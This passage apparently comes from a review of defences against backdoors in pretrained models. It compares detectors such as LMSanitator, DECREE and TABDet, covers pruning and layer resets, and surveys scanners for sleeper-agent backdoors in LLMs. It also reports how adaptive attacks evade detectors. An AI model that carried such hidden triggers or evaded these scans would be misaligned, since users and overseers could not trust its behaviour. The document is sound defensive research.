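LMSanitator detected 92% of the backdoored models and flagged 6% of the clean ones. It did worst on the large version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, where it missed 27 of 120 backdoors. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's method would have to search all three kinds of output, which would produce more false alarms. If false alarms were independent across the searches, at least one search would flag about 14% of clean models.

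The false-alarm rate is also less certain than one would expect from 480 models, because the clean ones were copies of only four original models, fine-tuned on different datasets with different random seeds. To set the detector's thresholds, Wei and colleagues planted backdoors in five practice models for each model type, and a defender would have to do the same for a new type.

Besides their own models, they scanned two published by the NeuBA team, each with six planted vectors, and found 11 of the 12. Most triggers in a published NeuBA model failed in the fine-tuning test by Shen, Ji and colleagues, so a scan can evidently reveal a backdoor that would do little harm in a user's classifier.

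A check took between 6 and 44 minutes on one graphics card, depending on the model. For the smaller BERT, LMSanitator took about 7 minutes and PICCOLO about 6, so searching for vectors takes only slightly longer than searching for triggers.

### Why reach gives the backdoor away

Attacks such as POR work on many tasks because they give every text containing the same trigger the same vector. Whatever the task, inserting a few words into sentences with different meanings should not make their vectors identical, so a defender can look for this effect without knowing the task.

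An attacker could try to make the triggered inputs less uniform, and both teams tested attackers who knew the detector and tried to evade it. Attackers who evaded LMSanitator lost most of their control over the model. LMSanitator caught only 3% of the models with one evasive version of POR, but a trigger in that version produced its expected label in only 18% of news articles, compared with 99% in an easily detected version. Clean accuracy also fell from 92% to 88%.

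The trade-off was less severe for DECREE. The attack that evaded it had an average ASR of 70%, which is down from nearly 100% but would still be dangerous. Neither result rules out a better attack that evades detection while losing less of its effectiveness, since each team designed the attacks on its own detector.

The argument also depends on how an attack affects many tasks. Du and colleagues train UOR to group texts that share a trigger, so it should leave a similar trace. FAB also uses a fixed vector, though LMSanitator would have to be adapted to speech. SynGhost's triggered texts should cluster too, but its trigger is a sentence's structure, which vectors inserted at one point may not be able to imitate. Wei and colleagues tested triggers made of words and phrases. BadPre makes the model's output less informative without choosing a vector, so its triggered texts may not be uniform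 enough to detect.

A task-specific backdoor might also be visible in this way. *The Ripple Effect* found that triggered texts formed separate clusters even when the attacker had trained the model on just one task. Finding out which kind is harder to detect would require running both label-based and vector-based scanners on both kinds in the same models. PICCOLO's test covers part of that comparison, but the LMSanitator experiments do not include task-specific backdoors.

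### Why freezing the model helps both sides

Prompt-tuning leaves the pre-trained model unchanged, so the training doesn't erase the backdoor. When Wei and colleagues increased the amount of training data, POR's attack success rate gradually fell in fully fine-tuned models but stayed high in prompt-tuned ones.

Freezing also helps the defender, because a vector found before the user trains anything stays close to the output that the trigger produces in the finished classifier. After training on 6,000 news articles, the prompt-tuned model still mapped triggered texts near the attacker's vector, while the fully fine-tuned model mapped them far from it.

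While the classifier is in use, LMSanitator can therefore check inputs for the vectors it has already found. It compares the sign of each entry in a text's representation with the sign of the corresponding entry in a known vector. If more than 80% of the signs agree, it treats the text as triggered. It then removes words, one short stretch at a time, until the match disappears, and classifies the remaining text.

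Wei and colleagues estimate that a clean text would almost never cross the threshold. They treat the signs as 768 independent coin tosses, for which the chance of more than 80% agreement is about 10⁻⁶⁶. This model seems wrong, because their clean texts typically matched less than 70% of the signs, and even 70% would be about 11 standard deviations above the average for independent tosses. Triggered texts mostly matched more than 90%, so the threshold still separates the two groups well in practice.

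The monitor cut the ASR to below 5% in 50 of 72 combinations of attack, model and task, but left it above 15% in five. These figures count an attack as successful if any of six triggers caused an error, which is a demanding standard for a defence. But the researchers also gave the monitor any vectors its own search had missed. This probably helped little on average, since the search found 239 of 252 planted vectors in a separate test, but a monitor in real use could not recognise the vectors its search missed.

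Finding as many vectors as possible took between 3 and 24 hours per model, longer than deciding whether a model is backdoored. After that, monitoring slowed the classifier by 7% to 20%. In four cases where Wei and colleagues also tried the word filter ONION, LMSanitator reduced the ASR more than ONION did and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points on average, compared with 2.2 for ONION.

### TABDet, a task-agnostic detector of task-specific backdoors

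Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024) call their detector, TABDet, "task-agnostic" in *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*. The same trained detector can check models for sentence classification, question answering and named-entity recognition. The backdoors in their tests are task-specific, and the models have already learned a task.

TABDet inserts 62,599 common phrases into eight clean texts, one phrase at a time and in two positions, and records the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. The phrases need not include the true trigger, because a phrase that overlaps with it can be enough to disturb the model. In the sentence classifiers, accuracy fell from 97% to 2% with a full trigger and to 20% with only part of a longer trigger.

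The three tasks produce different numbers of probabilities, so TABDet reduces the probabilities to a fixed-size summary that preserves the extreme values. A small neural network then uses the summary to classify the model as clean or backdoored. To train this network, Lyu and colleagues needed 210 models that were already labelled.

The detector was tested on another 210 models. The reported metric is the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

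| Task | PICCOLO | TABDet trained on that task only | TABDet trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Question answering | Not applicable | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Named-entity recognition | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The AUC doesn't fix a threshold, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. In a smaller test with the attacks EP and RIPPLES, TABDet caught 10 of 11 backdoored models and flagged none of 9 clean ones. A single scan takes about a million runs of the model, since each phrase goes into 16 texts.

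With an AUC of 0.87, PICCOLO can find ordinary backdoors in sentence classifiers reasonably well, so its failure on POR was probably due to the type of backdoor as well as the scanner's general quality.

A user could run TABDet after fine-tuning a model with a task-agnostic backdoor, but it might not work because it relies on backdoored models being unusually confident in a wrong label. In the entropy experiment, POR's triggers left a classifier uncertain. Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that TABDet cannot handle style-based triggers.

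### Resetting layers and pruning

A defender who suspects a backdoor but cannot find its vector might damage the model in the hope of destroying the backdoor before the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues tried this on TransTroj, using a ResNet-18 with pet-breed recognition as the user's task and a dog breed as the target.

| Treatment | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 88.3% |
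| Resetting the last four convolutional layers | 32.9% | 79.5% |
| Pruning half of the channels | 89.6% | 76.7% |

Resetting replaces a layer's weights with random values before the user fine-tunes the model. The backdoor stayed strong until the reset reached the fourth-to-last layer, which suggests that much of it lies below the top of the network. Even then, the attack success rate remained far above chance.

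Pruning switches off channels that are inactive on clean pictures, on the assumption that only the backdoor uses them. TransTroj's trigger imitates a real class, so it probably uses channels that clean pictures need too. This would explain why pruning lowered accuracy by more than 11 points but the ASR by only 10.

Wang and colleagues conclude that TransTroj resists both treatments. But they designed the attack, and their test was difficult for a defender. The pet-breed task has few training pictures, and a user with more data might retrain the reset layers without losing so much accuracy. The results cover one model and one task, so they do not rule out a better balance between removing the backdoor and keeping accuracy on other models or tasks.

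### Scanners for general-purpose language models

A backdoor in a language model that writes text can be detected through what the model has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, that tries to make a model reproduce examples from its poisoned training data. The scanner looks for strings that recur in these examples, then ranks them as possible triggers by how they affect the model's attention and output. The defender needs to run the model and inspect its internals, but does not need to retrain it or to know the trigger or unwanted behaviour.

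According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

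Another scanner provides clues about the trigger without setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports tests of it on two backdoored models that other teams built. One was a reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model, and the scanner's top-ranked prompts closely resembled its trigger. The other came from the BEEAR experiments, and its trigger was a passage from a Shakespeare play. The scanner found prompts about playing an archaic character, which are related to the trigger but don't identify the passage.

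None of these prompts made either model misbehave, so a tester who looked only at the answers would have learned nothing from them. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that phrases similar to a trigger often have no effect. But someone still has to decide whether a group of odd prompts is evidence of a backdoor, and two successes don't show how often clean models produce equally suspicious groups.

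Defenders can also monitor a language model's internal representations during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites evidence that simple classifiers detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. It cautions that the signal might not appear in other model families or in backdoors built to avoid the classifier.

### Who can check, and with what

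The search for a backdoor can happen at several points between training and use, and the person searching has different access at each.

| Who checks | What they can inspect | Suitable checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Training data and weights | Screening the data, scanning the model before release | The publisher may be the attacker |
| Model hub | Weights and general sample data | Vector-based scans such as DECREE and LMSanitator | The hub does not know the future task |
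| User who downloads the model | Weights, task data and the finished classifier | All scans, plus monitoring in use | Every user has to repeat the work |
| User of a hosted service | Inputs and outputs only | Input filters and tests with suspected triggers | No access to weights or representations |

An honest publisher can release a backdoored model if somebody else has poisoned part of its training data. *DeDe* (2024), a defence for image encoders, notes that the lack of labels makes poisoned examples harder to find even when the defender has the whole training set. DeDe tries to recognise triggered inputs with a decoder that maps representations back to images.

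A hub can run vector-based scans because they don't require a task. If 50 users build classifiers on one image encoder, the hub can scan the encoder once with DECREE in less than a minute. Scanning the 50 classifiers with Neural Cleanse would take hours and might reveal the backdoor only in the tasks that contain the attacker's target. The benefit is greater for prompt-tuned language models, because the vectors found in one search can protect every classifier that shares the frozen model.

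Wei and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Hugging Face, a site where people share models, had more than 60,000 of them and could not practically review each one. The computing time for automatic scans would have been manageable. If all 60,000 had been text models that took LMSanitator 16 minutes each, the scans would have taken 16,000 hours on one graphics card, or about three weeks on 32 cards.

False alarms would have been a bigger obstacle. Suppose 60 of a hub's 60,000 models had a backdoor that LMSanitator was designed to find. At the rates in the main test, it would catch about 55 of them but also flag about 3,600 clean models, so only 1.5% of its warnings would be correct. The hub would need a second, more specific check before it removed a model or accused its publisher.

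An upstream scan also cannot detect a backdoor introduced after the hub scans the model, which can happen if a user fine-tunes on poisoned data or downloads an adapter from someone else. The user is the first person who can test the finished classifier with its real labels, so the hub cannot do that check.
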